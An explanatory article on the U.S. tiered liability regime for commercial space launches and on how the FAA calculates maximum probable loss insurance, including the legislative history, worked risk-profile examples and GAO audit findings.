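# Tiered risk-sharing and maximum probable loss insurance in commercial space launch

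## How losses from a launch accident are divided

A company that launches rockets commercially from the United States needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If a licensed rocket harms people or property on the ground, the licensing rules divide the loss into three tiers. The company holding the licence (the licensee) insures the first. The federal government may pay for the second, if Congress provides the money. Whoever is legally liable for the accident bears anything beyond that. Congress set up this division in 1988 by amending the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984. It has since renewed the federal part ten times, and that part now expires on 30 September 2028.

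### One accident and who pays for it

Suppose a rocket veers off course a minute after lift-off and breaks up, and burning debris falls on a town near the launch site. The debris kills some people, seriously injures others and burns down a street of houses. The survivors sue the launch company, the engine manufacturer and the owner of the satellite on board. This example has to be hypothetical. In a report to Congress that includes figures for 2016, the FAA noted that no launch or reentry had yet killed or seriously injured a third party.

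A third party is, roughly, anyone who was not taking part in the launch. The FAA's *Liability Risk-Sharing Regime For U.S. Commercial Space Transportation* (2002), a study that Congress ordered, also counts government employees and the employees of government contractors as third parties, even when they are working on the launch. A technician employed by the satellite owner is not a third party. The companies in a launch agree beforehand to bear their own losses and those of their staff, so the employer is responsible for the technician's claim.

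Before the launch, the FAA calculates a maximum probable loss (MPL), the greatest dollar loss it reasonably expects the launch to cause. The licensee must carry insurance for that amount or show that it has the money another way, such as in escrow. In this example, the MPL is $150 million. The policy must protect the licensee, its customer, the contractors and subcontractors of both, and the United States government and its contractors, so the same amount is available whichever of them a court finds liable.

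If the successful claims come to $90 million, the insurer pays them all. If they come to $400 million, the insurer pays $150 million and the other $250 million falls to the second tier. The industry calls this tier indemnification, but the term overstates the legal commitment, because the government pays only to the extent that Congress has appropriated the money or passes an act to provide it. If the claims come to $5 billion, they exceed the second tier's cap, which is now about $4 billion (the arithmetic is below). The remaining $850 million or so is the third tier, which the liable company must pay itself until its assets run out.

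This division has two exceptions. The government pays nothing in the second tier for harm that results from the licensee's willful misconduct. If the insurer refuses a claim because of an exclusion that the Secretary of Transportation considers usual for that type of policy, the government may pay from the first dollar, even if losses do not exceed $150 million.

The government often owns the launch site, and the licensee also insures the site's buildings and equipment, up to a separate MPL for government property. Above that amount, the government gives up its claim and bears the loss.

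Congress also capped the insurance a licensee must buy. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 51—National and Commercial Space Programs*, the caps for one launch are $500 million for third-party claims and $100 million for government property, or less if the world insurance market offers less at reasonable cost. The second tier starts where the required insurance ends. If the FAA calculated an MPL of $700 million for a very large rocket, the licensee would insure $500 million, and the remaining $200 million would fall to the second tier, the federal government.

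### Why Congress added the federal tier

The 1984 act addressed the government's financial exposure but did little to reduce the launch company's. A licensee had to buy whatever insurance the Department of Transportation considered necessary, though the act gave the department no method for choosing the amount. (The licensing office did not move into the FAA until 1995.) The company remained liable, without limit, for everything the insurance did not cover.

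Before commercial launches began, companies launched rockets as government contractors, and the government carried their liability. They lost this protection when they launched commercially. The Air Force, which ran launch ranges the new industry needed, drew up a model agreement requiring commercial users to accept third-party liability up to the maximum available insurance and to hold the government harmless. It later softened these terms, leaving any uninsured remainder to be settled under ordinary law. At hearings in 1987 and 1988, company witnesses told Congress that they had to "bet the company" on every launch or stay out of the business.

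Launch companies could not simply buy more insurance, because what existed was scarce and expensive. The brokers Alexander & Alexander testified that space insurers had lost heavily in the late 1980s, that the market was too volatile for anyone to price a policy well, and that there were too few launches. The shortage of launches is the hardest of these problems to fix. A car insurer can predict next year's claims because accidents average out across millions of drivers. The 1988 forecast was for 20 to 30 internationally competed commercial launches a year over the next decade, which is too few to average out the losses from a once-in-a-lifetime catastrophe. The brokers' testimony deserves more weight than the same complaint from the launch companies, since brokers make their living by placing insurance and had no obvious reason to understate what the private market could cover. Congress's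 research staff made the same point in a report that June.

American launch companies also faced competition from Arianespace, the European launch company, which had taken the dominant share of the commercial satellite business while the Space Shuttle was grounded for two years after the 1986 Challenger accident. The European, Soviet and Chinese governments subsidised their launchers and accepted the liability risk. The American companies asked for terms close to those NASA had offered its Shuttle customers. NASA had typically required $500 million of liability insurance for a single satellite ($750 million when several flew together), had the power to indemnify the owners above that amount, and made everyone on board waive claims for damage to one another's property. The 1988 amendments have recognisably the same design, including the $500 million figure.

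Several people at the hearings thought this was a mistake. Joel Greenberg, the president of Princeton Synergetics, testified that indemnification by itself had no bearing on international competitiveness, because it was only one part of the state support that foreign launchers received. Some insurers objected to the $500 million ceiling. They argued that a market for larger policies would never develop if no licensee had to buy one, and that taxpayers would cover the rest. Senator Ernest Hollings, who chaired the Senate committee in charge, had "serious reservations" and wondered why launch companies should get what other American industries did not.

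The Reagan administration also opposed the bill. It wanted a legal cap on non-economic damages, and an insurance pool among the launch companies in place of federal money. The pool was a weak proposal because there were so few companies to spread losses over, which was also why ordinary insurance was struggling. Bill Nelson, who chaired the House subcommittee, responded to the proposed cap by saying that tort reform was outside his committee's jurisdiction and too controversial to help in time.

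Congress made one concession to the administration, cutting the second tier's duration from the ten years the sponsors had proposed to five. The amendments became law on 15 November 1988, before the department had issued any launch licences.

### The treaty behind the first tier

The government also had its own liability to consider. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States bears international responsibility for national activities in space. Article II of the Liability Convention of 1972 makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the surface of the earth or to aircraft in flight, which means that the victim's government does not have to show that anyone was at fault. It does have to show fault for damage in orbit. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory, so a private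 launch from Florida makes the United States a launching state. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) lists these treaty obligations among the motives for the 1988 amendments.

If the debris in this example fell on a fishing village in another country instead of the American town, the treaty would allow that country's government to claim compensation from the United States. The licensee's policy must therefore name the United States as an insured party, at no cost to the U.S. government, so that the insurer pays the treaty claim first, up to the MPL.

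The United States would owe money under the treaty for damage abroad whether or not the second tier existed. With the second tier, it gives up the chance to recover some of that money from the launch company, which it could have required to contribute under the 1984 act. The treaty covers only harm to other states and their people, so for damage at home the second tier adds to what the government would otherwise pay. The complaint that the second tier is a gift to industry is therefore stronger for damage at home than for damage abroad. The cap on the second tier applies to claims against the companies and people involved in the launch, and does not limit what the United States owes other states under the treaty.

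### What the federal cap is worth today

Congress fixed the second tier at $1.5 billion above the required insurance, "plus additional amounts necessary to reflect inflation occurring after January 1, 1989". The cap in any later year is therefore

$1.5 billion × (price level in that year ÷ price level in January 1989).

Using the consumer price index, the FAA arrived at approximately $3 billion for 2016. Prices had doubled, in other words, over about 27 and a half years, and that works out at 2.5 percent a year. The same rate can be checked against the official figure for 2012, which was about $2.7 billion:

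$1.5 billion × 1.025^23.5 ≈ $2.7 billion.

Carrying the 2016 figure forward ten years gives

$3 billion × 1.025^10 ≈ $3.8 billion.

This extrapolation is probably a little low, because prices rose much faster than 2.5 percent a year in the early 2020s. About $4 billion is a reasonable working estimate for 2026.

The ceilings on the first tier have no such adjustment. They were $500 million and $100 million in 1988, and the Congressional Research Service reported the same amounts in June 2025. The Secretary of Transportation is required by law to review the two amounts every year and propose changes to match the insurance market, and a proposed change takes effect 30 days after the report reaches Congress. If the $500 million ceiling had kept pace with prices, it would now be about $1.3 billion. The most that a licensee can be required to insure has therefore lost more than half its real value,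 while the federal layer above it has kept its value. As a result, inflation has been shifting risk from licensees to the government, but only for launches whose MPL comes near the ceiling.

When claims exceed the insurance, the President must send Congress a compensation plan. According to the statute's text in PolicyRisk's *§50915 Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, a plan for a single event "may not be for more than $1,500,000,000", and that clause has no inflation wording. On a literal reading, the plan is capped at $1.5 billion even though the government's limit for one accident is about $4 billion. Congress could approve more after a real disaster, so the cap may never matter, but victims can't count on the larger figure.

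### Ten renewals and the 2028 date

In 1988, Congress authorized the second tier for five years so that it would have to reconsider the arrangement once the industry and its insurers had some experience. Congress then extended the tier many times.

| Year of the act | Second tier extended to |
|---|---|
| 1988 (original) | December 1993 |
| 1992 | December 1999 |
| 1999 | December 2000 |
| 2000 | December 2001 |
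| 2000 (second act) | December 2004 |
| 2004 | December 2009 |
| 2009 | December 2012 |
| 2013 | December 2013 |
| 2014 | December 2016 |
| 2015 | September 2025 |
| 2024 | September 2028 |

The first extension passed with little controversy. By 1999 there was disagreement about whether the industry still needed the help, and Congress, unable to settle the question, extended the tier for one year through an appropriations act for veterans' affairs and housing. The second of the acts passed in 2000 also ordered the study that the FAA delivered in 2002. An industry committee advising the FAA recommended dropping the expiry date or, failing that, extending the tier by at least ten years. Industry representatives complained that foreign competitors were using the date against them in sales talks. Congress kept an expiry date, and in 2013 and 2014 it extended the tier only after the previous date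 had passed.

The latest extension was part of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification* reports that Senate leaders included it in a package of 93 amendments to the bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The final text, which SpaceNews reported in December 2024, moved the expiry date from September 2025 to September 2028.

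The second tier covers any licence for which the FAA has received a complete and valid application by 30 September 2028, even if the launch takes place later. A lapse would therefore affect new applicants first, while companies already holding licences would continue under the old terms.

The statute as it stood on 5 April 2026 still has the 2028 date. Mondaq's *U.S. Space Dominance* (2026) describes two other developments in launch policy this year, a National Space Transportation Policy issued on 20 August and an FAA proposal of 30 July to waive several statutes, mostly environmental ones, for launch and spaceport licences. The government expects as many as 10,000 licensed launches and reentries by 2035, compared with 113 in fiscal year 2023. The required insurance and the federal cap apply separately to each launch, so growth near that scale would multiply the number of launches for which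 the government backs a private company. Congress will have to consider that when it decides on the next renewal.

The subsection that contains the expiry date also excludes permits, which the FAA issues, separately from licences, for experimental flights. A permit holder must insure against the maximum probable loss, just as a licensee must, but there is no second tier above the insurance. If a permitted test flight came down on the imagined town and caused $400 million of harm, and the insurance covered $150 million, whoever was liable would have to pay the remaining $250 million.

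## Calculating the maximum probable loss

The example of the rocket that fell on a town assumed an MPL of $150 million. For a real launch, the FAA calculates the figure, and much of the work is deciding which accidents are too unlikely to insure against. For most third parties, the agency counts a loss only if the launch has at least a 1 in 10 million chance of causing one that large. Worse accidents are still possible, and *Financial Responsibility*, an FAA guidance page for launch operators, states that the MPL "is NOT the maximum possible loss".

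Until 2015, the FAA calculated the maximum probable loss with a short multiplication. It now simulates thousands of ways a given rocket could fail on its route and reads the value off a curve.

### What the applicant sends and what comes back

The applicant supplies most of the information for the calculation. Appendix A of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Responsibility* (2006), the regulation on launch insurance, first requires a description of the mission that covers the route, the orbit, when each stage separates and where the stages will land. The applicant also describes the rocket's dimensions, motors and propellants, any toxic or radioactive material in the payload, and any flight safety system, such as equipment to destroy a rocket that strays off course.

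The FAA asks the applicant for a flow diagram of the work before lift-off, from the arrival of the rocket's parts to the countdown. For each hazardous operation, such as fuelling or installing explosive devices, the applicant names the building and the facilities next to it, and gives the largest number of government personnel and outsiders who could be in danger.

The flight data take more effort to prepare. The applicant identifies the ways the rocket could fail and estimates a probability for each. It gives the rocket's position and velocity every second, for the planned path and for paths at the edge of normal sideways variation. It calculates how the rocket would tumble if a steering nozzle jammed at various angles, repeating the calculation for failure times two to four seconds apart. It also estimates how many fragments a break-up would produce, the area in which they could kill, and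 how strongly air resistance would slow them.

A company that flies the same rocket repeatedly can certify that data from an earlier application still apply instead of sending them again. It remains responsible for keeping the information accurate and must promptly report changes in writing.

Before the FAA sets the insurance requirement, it consults the federal agencies that are involved in the launch or whose people or property are at risk. It must issue the MPL within 90 days of receiving the request and all the required information, and must tell the applicant if consultation may cause a delay. The FAA can amend the MPL in response to new information until the licensed activity ends. If it does, it changes the insurance requirement by a further order.

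Anyone can also ask for a determination before applying for a licence. This matters to a company still choosing a launch site, since the same rocket can need very different amounts of insurance at different sites.

The FAA normally sets four maximum probable loss figures for a launch, covering third parties and government property separately, both before and during flight. It

 separates the two phases because an accident on the pad threatens the people and buildings nearby, while a rocket in flight can hit towns much farther away. For a reentry, the agency does not calculate a separate figure for the work after landing, because that work is usually brief.

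The FAA's *Financial Responsibility Requirements as Determined by the Maximum Probable Loss (MPL) Process* (2016) lists the amounts for each licence then in force. These four all date from 2016:

| Vehicle and launch site | Third parties, before flight | Third parties, flight | Government property, before flight | Government property, flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antares 230, Wallops | $9 million | $90 million | $5 million | $44 million |
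| Falcon 9 to the space station, Cape Canaveral | $12 million | $45 million | $13 million | $100 million |
| Falcon 9 to geostationary orbit, Cape Canaveral | $12 million | $30 million | $13 million | $100 million |
| SpaceShipTwo, Mojave | $3 million | $45 million | $0 | $0 |

The two Falcon 9 rows differ only in the flight figure for third parties, probably because of the route. A rocket bound for the space station flies northeast, roughly along the Atlantic coast, while one bound for geostationary orbit heads out over the ocean. The $100 million for government property is the legal ceiling, so the calculated loss may have been higher. SpaceShipTwo flew from a civilian airport, where there was no federal launch range to damage.

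### The overlay method

From the early 1990s, the licensing office used what it called the overlay method. According to the FAA's report to Congress, an analyst first estimated the area in which debris from a break-up would kill or seriously injure unsheltered people, then multiplied it by the local population density to estimate the number of casualties. In the launch area, the analyst applied a factor of 1.5 to allow for fires and collapsing buildings. The analyst then counted $3 million per casualty and added half of that total for property damage.

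Suppose, with invented numbers, that the debris would cover 0.02 square kilometres of a district near the launch site where 400 people live in each square kilometre:

- People hit by debris: 0.02 × 400 = 8
- With fires and collapsing buildings: 8 × 1.5 = 12
- Cost of casualties: 12 × $3 million = $36 million
- Property damage: 0.5 × $36 million = $18 million
- MPL: $54 million

The FAA's insurance requirements for the Atlas V rocket appear to follow this calculation. Each casualty adds $4.5 million, made up of $3 million for the casualty and half that amount for property. In 2006 and 2007, the agency set requirements for launches from Cape Canaveral of $45 million, $112.5 million, $193.5 million and $261 million for versions of the rocket with zero, one, two and three solid boosters. These amounts correspond to exactly 10, 25, 43 and 58 casualties. The FAA's list gives only dollar amounts,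 so the casualty counts are a reconstruction, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. The required insurance rose with the size of the rocket because a larger rocket made a larger debris field.

The multiplication estimates the cost of one break-up but leaves out how likely it is. According to *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), insurers' standard practice was to simulate tens of thousands of accidents and find the probability of each level of loss. The FAA acknowledged that its own results did not necessarily match the real risks of a launch. It defended its method as simple and conservative, meaning that the method erred towards high figures and so limited what the government might have to pay.

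Reviewers disagreed about whether the FAA's method overstated or understated casualties. In 2012 GAO warned that using a single accident might significantly understate them. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) reported that the FAA's own contractors thought the casualty estimates had probably been too high and the accident behind them unrealistic. Both criticisms could be right about different launches. If nobody has calculated the probability of the chosen accident, that accident may be far worse than the 1 in 10 million case for one rocket and much milder for another.

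The method worked badly for small rockets in remote areas and for reentries, probably partly because it uses the average population density of a whole district. If debris covers 0.01 square kilometres of ranch land with two people per square kilometre, multiplying the two gives 0.02 casualties. That average doesn't show that the debris would almost always hit nobody but would, on rare occasions, hit a house with a family inside.

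### Simulating the failures

In 2003 the FAA asked ACTA, a contractor that also analysed launch risks for the Air Force and NASA, to look for a more rigorous method. The research took more than a decade, partly because funding was intermittent. ACTA had to model how people cluster together, estimate the cost of repairing damaged buildings, and compute an accurate curve in a reasonable time. In August 2014 the FAA commissioned a version for routine use, which ACTA finished in January 2016. The FAA dates the switch to the new method to April 2015, while GAO mostly gives April 2016. The two dates may mark the method's first use and its full adoption.

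The FAA calls the result a risk profile, a curve that gives the probability that the launch will cause at least a given number of casualties. The analyst builds it in four steps.

1. The computer simulates thousands of accidents, covering every moment at which the rocket might fail and each way it might then behave. It might explode at once, for instance, or veer off and break up later. Each simulated accident has its own probability.
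2. For each accident, the program predicts where every fragment lands and whether it hits or falls close to a person or building. It records a whole number of casualties: none, exactly one, exactly two and so on.
3. The program groups the accidents by that number and adds up their probabilities. This produces a histogram that shows the probability of exactly one casualty, exactly two, and so on.
4. Starting from the worst accidents, it adds up the bars of the histogram. The running total is the probability of at least that many casualties.

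In symbols, if accident *i* has probability *pᵢ* and causes *nᵢ* casualties, the height of the curve at *n* is

R(n) = the sum of *pᵢ* over all accidents with *nᵢ* ≥ *n*.

It is essential that step 2 count casualties in whole numbers. Suppose a rocket fails in a certain way and its debris has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a school bus carrying 50 people. An analyst who averaged the outcomes would record half a casualty for that failure, and the calculation would no longer show that 50 casualties were possible. When the program treats each possible landing of the debris as a separate event, it keeps the 50-casualty outcome and assigns it a small probability.

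The curve normally covers only debris. The FAA generally leaves out toxic clouds and blast waves that the atmosphere focuses on distant places, because its safety rules already restrict them. But toxic releases have contributed to the curve on rare occasions, according to a 2023 FAA briefing reproduced in SpARC's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024). SpARC, a committee of launch companies, insurers, brokers and others, advised the FAA on revising the insurance rules.

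### Reading the curve at the threshold

The FAA uses a threshold probability to convert the curve into an amount of insurance. For most third parties, the regulation sets this threshold at 1 in 10 million per launch. The analyst finds the largest number of casualties that the launch has at least that chance of causing and multiplies it by $3 million.

The following launch is invented, and the calculation covers only casualties. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only three accidents could hurt anybody. The table shows how often each would happen if the launch were repeated 100 million times.

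| Casualties | Launches with exactly this many | Launches with at least this many | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 30 | 9 | 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 million |

The second column is the histogram. The third column adds it up from the bottom: 1, then 1 + 9, then 1 + 9 + 90. At least 30 casualties would occur in 10 launches out of 100 million, which is 1 in 10 million and just meets the threshold. At least 100 casualties would occur only once, which falls short. The third-party figure is therefore

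30 × $3 million = $90 million.

If the worst accident happened and claims came to $3 million for each of the 100 casualties, they would total $300 million, of which $210 million would fall to the second tier.

The threshold leaves the government with a very small chance of having to pay. If licensees carried out 10,000 launches a year, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of causing claims above the insurance, the second tier would be needed about once in a thousand years. This estimate depends on the simulated probabilities being right and on real claims averaging no more than $3 million per casualty.

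The choice of 1 in 10 million was a policy decision, which the licensing office explained in 1996 in a passage SpARC quotes. The office believed that strict safety rules at federal ranges kept the chance of a launch injuring any third party to about 1 in 1 million or less. A threshold of 1 in 1 million would therefore have made the MPL zero, and licensees would have needed no third-party insurance, which the office did not think Congress had intended. It picked a threshold ten times lower so that the MPL would be above zero. The committee wants the FAA to adopt 1 in 1 million, but the Code of Federal Regulations still had the original threshold in July 2026.

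A higher threshold, 1 in 100,000, applies to government property, government personnel involved in the launch, and people working at neighbouring launch operations. The FAA's reason is that the government accepts more risk when it supports launches than the uninvolved public does. The higher threshold therefore requires less insurance for the same danger. If the three accidents in the table threatened only range workers, the figure would be zero, because the chance of any casualty is 1 in 1 million, well below the threshold. Government employees not involved in the launch fall under the stricter 1 in 10 million threshold, like the rest of the public.

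Range workers count as third parties because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids the government to take on an open-ended liability that Congress has neither funded nor authorized. The licensee's insurance therefore covers their injuries. These workers typically include military staff and contractors on a federal range, but are usually just FAA inspectors at a private or state-owned site.

### Why the average does not settle the amount

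Before the FAA licenses a launch, it also checks a separate safety measure, the expected casualties, which is the average number of casualties per launch. The FAA's *Expected Casualty Calculations* gives an early formula:

expected casualties = the sum, over all possible events, of probability × casualty area × population density.

Both measures draw on much of the same data, and the average can be found from the risk profile because it equals the area under the curve. In the invented launch, the histogram gives (90 × 10) + (9 × 30) + (1 × 100) = 1,270 casualties in 100 million launches, or 12.7 per million launches. The curve is at 100 for the first 10 casualties, 10 for the next 20 and 1 for the last 70, so the area under it is also (10 × 100) + (20 × 10) + (70 × 1) = 1,270. For a real launch, the area under a curve for debris alone equals only the debris part of the expected casualties,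 because under a 2016 rule the FAA adds together the risks from three hazards to find the total.

The average reveals little about how bad a rare accident could be. Here are three more invented launches, each with only one possible accident:

| Launch | The accident | Its probability | Expected casualties per million launches | MPL, casualties only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over scattered ranches | 1 casualty | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $3 million |
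| Past a small town | 50 casualties | 1 in 5 million | 10 | $150 million |
| Past a full stadium | 1,000 casualties | 1 in 100 million | 10 | $0 |

All three have the same expected casualties, and all would have met the FAA's former safety limit of 30 per million launches, but the licensee flying past the town needs 50 times as much insurance as the one flying over the ranches. ACTA had to model clustering for the same reason. A hundred people in one church can produce the same population density and average number of casualties as a hundred people spread along a valley, but one piece of debris can hurt all of them only if they are in the church.

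The stadium launch has the worst possible accident of the three, but it needs no third-party insurance because the probability of its only accident is below the threshold. If that accident happened, the casualties would cost $3 billion at the FAA's rate, and the whole amount would fall to the second tier. Real launches have many possible accidents and would seldom be so extreme. But under any cut-off, the licensee's premium is the same whether accidents rarer than the threshold would injure a hundred people or a hundred thousand.

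The expected number of casualties puts an upper limit on the MPL. If a launch has at least a 1 in 10 million chance of causing *n* casualties or more, those accidents alone contribute at least *n* ÷ 10 million to the expected casualties. A launch with 10 expected casualties per million can therefore have at most 100 casualties at the 1 in 10 million threshold, or $300 million. It would reach that maximum only if its entire risk came from a single possible accident with 100 casualties and a probability of exactly 1 in 10 million. A stricter safety limit therefore also lowers the upper limit on the insurance requirement, provided that both calculations cover the same people and hazards.

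### Property

The risk profile method includes a second curve for damage to buildings. The program records which structures the debris hits in each simulated accident and builds a histogram of the damage. The analyst converts this into a curve showing the probability of losses at or above each amount. The model covers only generic buildings, such as ordinary houses and shops. If a launch endangers a specialised structure, such as another company's launch pad, the FAA estimates the damage case by case.

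In practice, the FAA has also kept a shortcut from the overlay method. GAO found that the agency still estimated property damage as a percentage of casualty costs, though it had cut the percentage from 50 to 25 after tests showed that the old figure was too high. For the hypothetical launch with 30 casualties at the threshold, the shortcut would add $22.5 million to the $90 million in casualty costs. It is least reliable where people and expensive property are in different places. In a residential area, it probably overestimates property damage because houses cost little compared with the $3 million that the FAA assigns to each casualty. If a rocket destroys an empty neighboring launch complex, there may be no casualties, and the shortcut would greatly underestimate the damage.

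These errors usually matter less than errors in counting people. The FAA told SpARC that casualties, rather than property, determine about 80 percent of the third-party requirements for flight and nearly all of those for the period before flight.

The FAA values government facilities at their current replacement cost and leaves out any loss from interrupting work at the range. It counts fixed buildings and equipment on or next to the federal range, including tracking stations along the route, and includes government property elsewhere in the third-party figure. It excludes movable items such as rockets and satellites because it assumes the government could have kept them out of the danger area.

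### The two programs

The FAA mainly uses two programs for these calculations, of which the Range Risk Analysis Tool (RRAT) is the more detailed. The Air Force, the Army, the Navy and NASA also use it to assess the danger launches pose to the public. It accounts for how a failing rocket behaves, how inert and explosive debris scatters, where people are, and how well different buildings protect them. The original software had to be modified before it could properly handle extreme accidents and property damage. FAA officials told GAO that RRAT suits coastal launch sites best, since many of these are near large populations, but that it takes a lot of labour to run.

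The FAA wrote the other program, the Risk Estimator Sub-orbital and Orbital Launch Vehicle and Entry (RESOLVE), itself. It began in 2006 as a way to estimate the risk from amateur rockets. RESOLVE is less detailed than the first program but much quicker. The agency uses it where a rough answer is good enough, such as for launches from sparsely populated areas, reentries, and distant regions that a rocket crosses on its way to orbit. NASA tested and checked the software under a contract that began in July 2015, and delivered its final report in August 2016.

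Neither program produces an MPL directly. FAA staff told SpARC that they combine several analyses, with different methods for people near the pad, people outside the site, nearby property and regions further along the route. Sometimes one valuable structure close to the pad determines the MPL. The analyst can then estimate it from the chance that debris will hit the structure and the structure's strength, without simulating the full range of accidents needed for a risk profile.

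## Checking the loss calculation

Since 2012, federal auditors, FAA contractors and a committee of space companies and insurers have examined the maximum probable loss. They disagree about whether it makes licensees buy too much insurance or too little. They argue about how realistic the simulated accidents are, what a casualty costs, and how unlikely a loss must be before the licensee can ignore it. The FAA has changed its simulation, but it still uses the casualty cost it chose in the 1980s and the probability threshold it explained in 1996.

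### What happens when one input changes

The hypothetical launch in the earlier risk profile example had three possible accidents. In 100 million launches, 90 would cause 10 casualties, 9 would cause 30, and one would cause 100. With a threshold of 1 in 10 million and $3 million per casualty, the third-party figure was $90 million. The table repeats this calculation with one input changed each time, again excluding property.

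| Input changed | Casualties at the threshold | Third-party figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | $90 million |
| Threshold of 1 in 1 million | 10 | $30 million |
| $5 million per casualty | 30 | $150 million |
| $6 million per casualty | 30 | $180 million |
| Every accident 10 percent less likely | 10 | $30 million |
| Every accident ten times as likely | 100 | $300 million |

Doubling the casualty cost doubles the casualty part of the figure for any launch, but the effect of the threshold is harder to predict. Here, the looser threshold removes two-thirds of the insurance. In the earlier example of a launch past a small town, the only possible accident would hurt 50 people and had a 1 in 5 million chance of happening. The looser threshold would cut the figure for that launch from $150 million to zero.

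The accident probabilities matter as much as the threshold. In this example, a 10 percent error in them can remove two-thirds of the insurance, because the 30-casualty accident only just meets the threshold. The analysis for a real launch simulates thousands of accidents and produces a smoother curve, though a crowded building under the flight path can still cause a sudden jump in it. Nobody knows the failure rate of a new rocket to within 10 percent after only a handful of flights.

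An outdated casualty cost has much the same effect as a looser threshold. Suppose the licensee insures $90 million but the courts award $6 million per casualty. The 30-casualty accident then produces $180 million of claims, half of which falls to the second tier. The chance that claims exceed the insurance rises from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. It would rise by the same amount if $3 million were the right casualty cost and the FAA loosened the threshold to 1 in 1 million.

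### What GAO's auditors found

GAO first audited the method in *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), which draws on FAA records, published literature, and interviews with insurers, brokers, launch companies and their customers, and firms that model catastrophes for the insurance industry. GAO did not recalculate the MPL for any launch. Its criticism of the casualty cost, for example, came from two insurers and two modelling companies, who thought $3 million was probably too low. The audit is therefore good evidence that the FAA had fallen behind insurance practice, but weaker evidence of how far off the FAA's figures were.

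Besides the casualty cost, GAO questioned using a single accident and adding a flat 50 percent for property damage. Modellers usually estimate the damage to buildings first and derive casualties from it, because a collapsing building hurts more people than one that stays up. A 2007 review by the FAA and consultants had already advised against the flat percentage, because forecast property losses were sometimes very large even when casualties were low. A broker gave GAO the example of a 2006 Air Force launch failure that caused about $30 million in property damage.

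FAA officials replied that their method was reasonable and erred on the high side. They had compared it with alternatives, including some that assessed the value of property near the launch site, and their own method had always given the larger figure. But they had compared them informally and kept no record, so the auditors could not check the results. The officials also doubted that a more elaborate model would be more accurate, since its input probabilities would still be rough estimates.

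The outside experts disagreed about whether anyone could model launch accidents credibly. One thought that researchers knew far less about what affects a launch than about hurricanes. Another thought credible models were possible, and a third blamed the federal tier for their absence, arguing that private insurers would have built them if they had carried the risk. The FAA's later work with ACTA showed that the modelling was at least feasible. But hurricane modellers have a lasting advantage because they can compare their predictions with decades of insurance claims.

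By 2017, the FAA had adopted the risk profile method and cut the allowance for property damage from 50% to 25% of casualty costs. GAO found that both changes tended to reduce insurance requirements. The property change alone lowers any figure calculated with that percentage by a sixth, because the multiplier on casualty costs falls from 1.5 to 1.25. Third-party requirements averaged about $99 million across the licences active in January 2012, and about $51 million across five licences in 2016. The two groups of licences covered different rockets and routes, so the new method may explain only part of the fall.

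The 2012 audit was concerned mainly with costs to the government. By 2017, the FAA had corrected the casualty counts, which its contractors thought were too high, and lowered the property percentage. But it had not changed the casualty cost, which they thought was too low. Each correction was reasonable alone, but together they moved risk from licensees to the second tier.

In 2015, Congress ordered the FAA to evaluate the method. It told the agency to ensure that the government did not face greater costs than intended and that companies did not have to buy more insurance than necessary. The FAA's evaluation was due in May 2016 but arrived in April 2017. GAO's auditors compared it with the law's requirements, read the contractors' reports and meeting minutes, and interviewed officials. In 2018, GAO concluded that the FAA had not fully done what Congress asked.

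The most important gap was that the FAA had not re-examined the threshold. Officials argued that a more accurate simulation already protected both companies and the government from error. GAO answered that a new simulation produces different figures, so it can shift costs between the two even if the threshold stays the same. GAO had the better argument, because a simulation can find the loss that has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening but cannot show that 1 in 10 million is the right place to divide the loss. The law gave the FAA little guidance because it did not state how much cost the government was supposed to bear.

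The FAA had also counted only the indirect costs of the new method, such as the extra data and the analysts' time. It had not estimated the effect on insurance premiums or on possible federal payments. Officials said launch companies were reluctant to disclose what they paid in premiums. The agency consulted the industry mostly through meetings with its advisory committee in 2013. In April 2016 it asked the committee what the report to Congress should include, but it did not ask for comments on the risk profile method before adopting it.

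The Department of Transportation accepted the 2018 recommendations but acted on them slowly. In June 2021, GAO said again that the FAA had not addressed them (Aviation Today, 2021). The following month, officials said they would finish other licensing work first, then address the recommendations when they next revised Part 440, the launch insurance regulation. In August 2026, GAO still listed three of the four as open: re-examining the threshold, estimating the direct costs, and consulting industry and insurers about them.

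GAO closed the fourth recommendation, which asked for a plan to produce guidance on choosing between the FAA's two simulation programs. In May 2026, the FAA told GAO that it now preferred RRAT, the more detailed program, for every launch. Its reasons included that RRAT can account for more sources of uncertainty and does not produce overly conservative estimates. It also described RRAT as automated and efficient, though officials said in 2018 that it took a lot of labour. The quicker program, RESOLVE, therefore no longer appears to have a regular role in setting insurance, even for remote sites and reentries.

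### Three million dollars per casualty

In the late 1980s, juries often awarded around $1 million for a death in a transport accident. The licensing office chose a more cautious $3 million per casualty, according to the FAA's *Report to Congress* (2017), and the figure has never changed.

Inflation has used up most of that safety margin. On the price index the FAA uses for the second tier's cap, prices doubled between 1989 and 2016. If the cap is now about $4 billion, prices are about 2.7 times their 1989 level, and an award of $1 million in 1989 is worth about $2.7 million today. Keeping the original three-to-one margin would require

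$3 million × (4 ÷ 1.5) = $8 million.

This is only a rough check, because jury awards may not follow consumer prices. But Congress indexed the federal layer's cap to inflation, and no one indexed the casualty cost that helps determine where that layer begins.

In 2012, FAA officials defended the $3 million figure by citing a 2002 study of the cost of aviation casualties. GAO replied that the 2002 data were also old. In autumn 2015, the FAA commissioned a new study from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre that advises the government. The institute's research suggested roughly doubling the figure.

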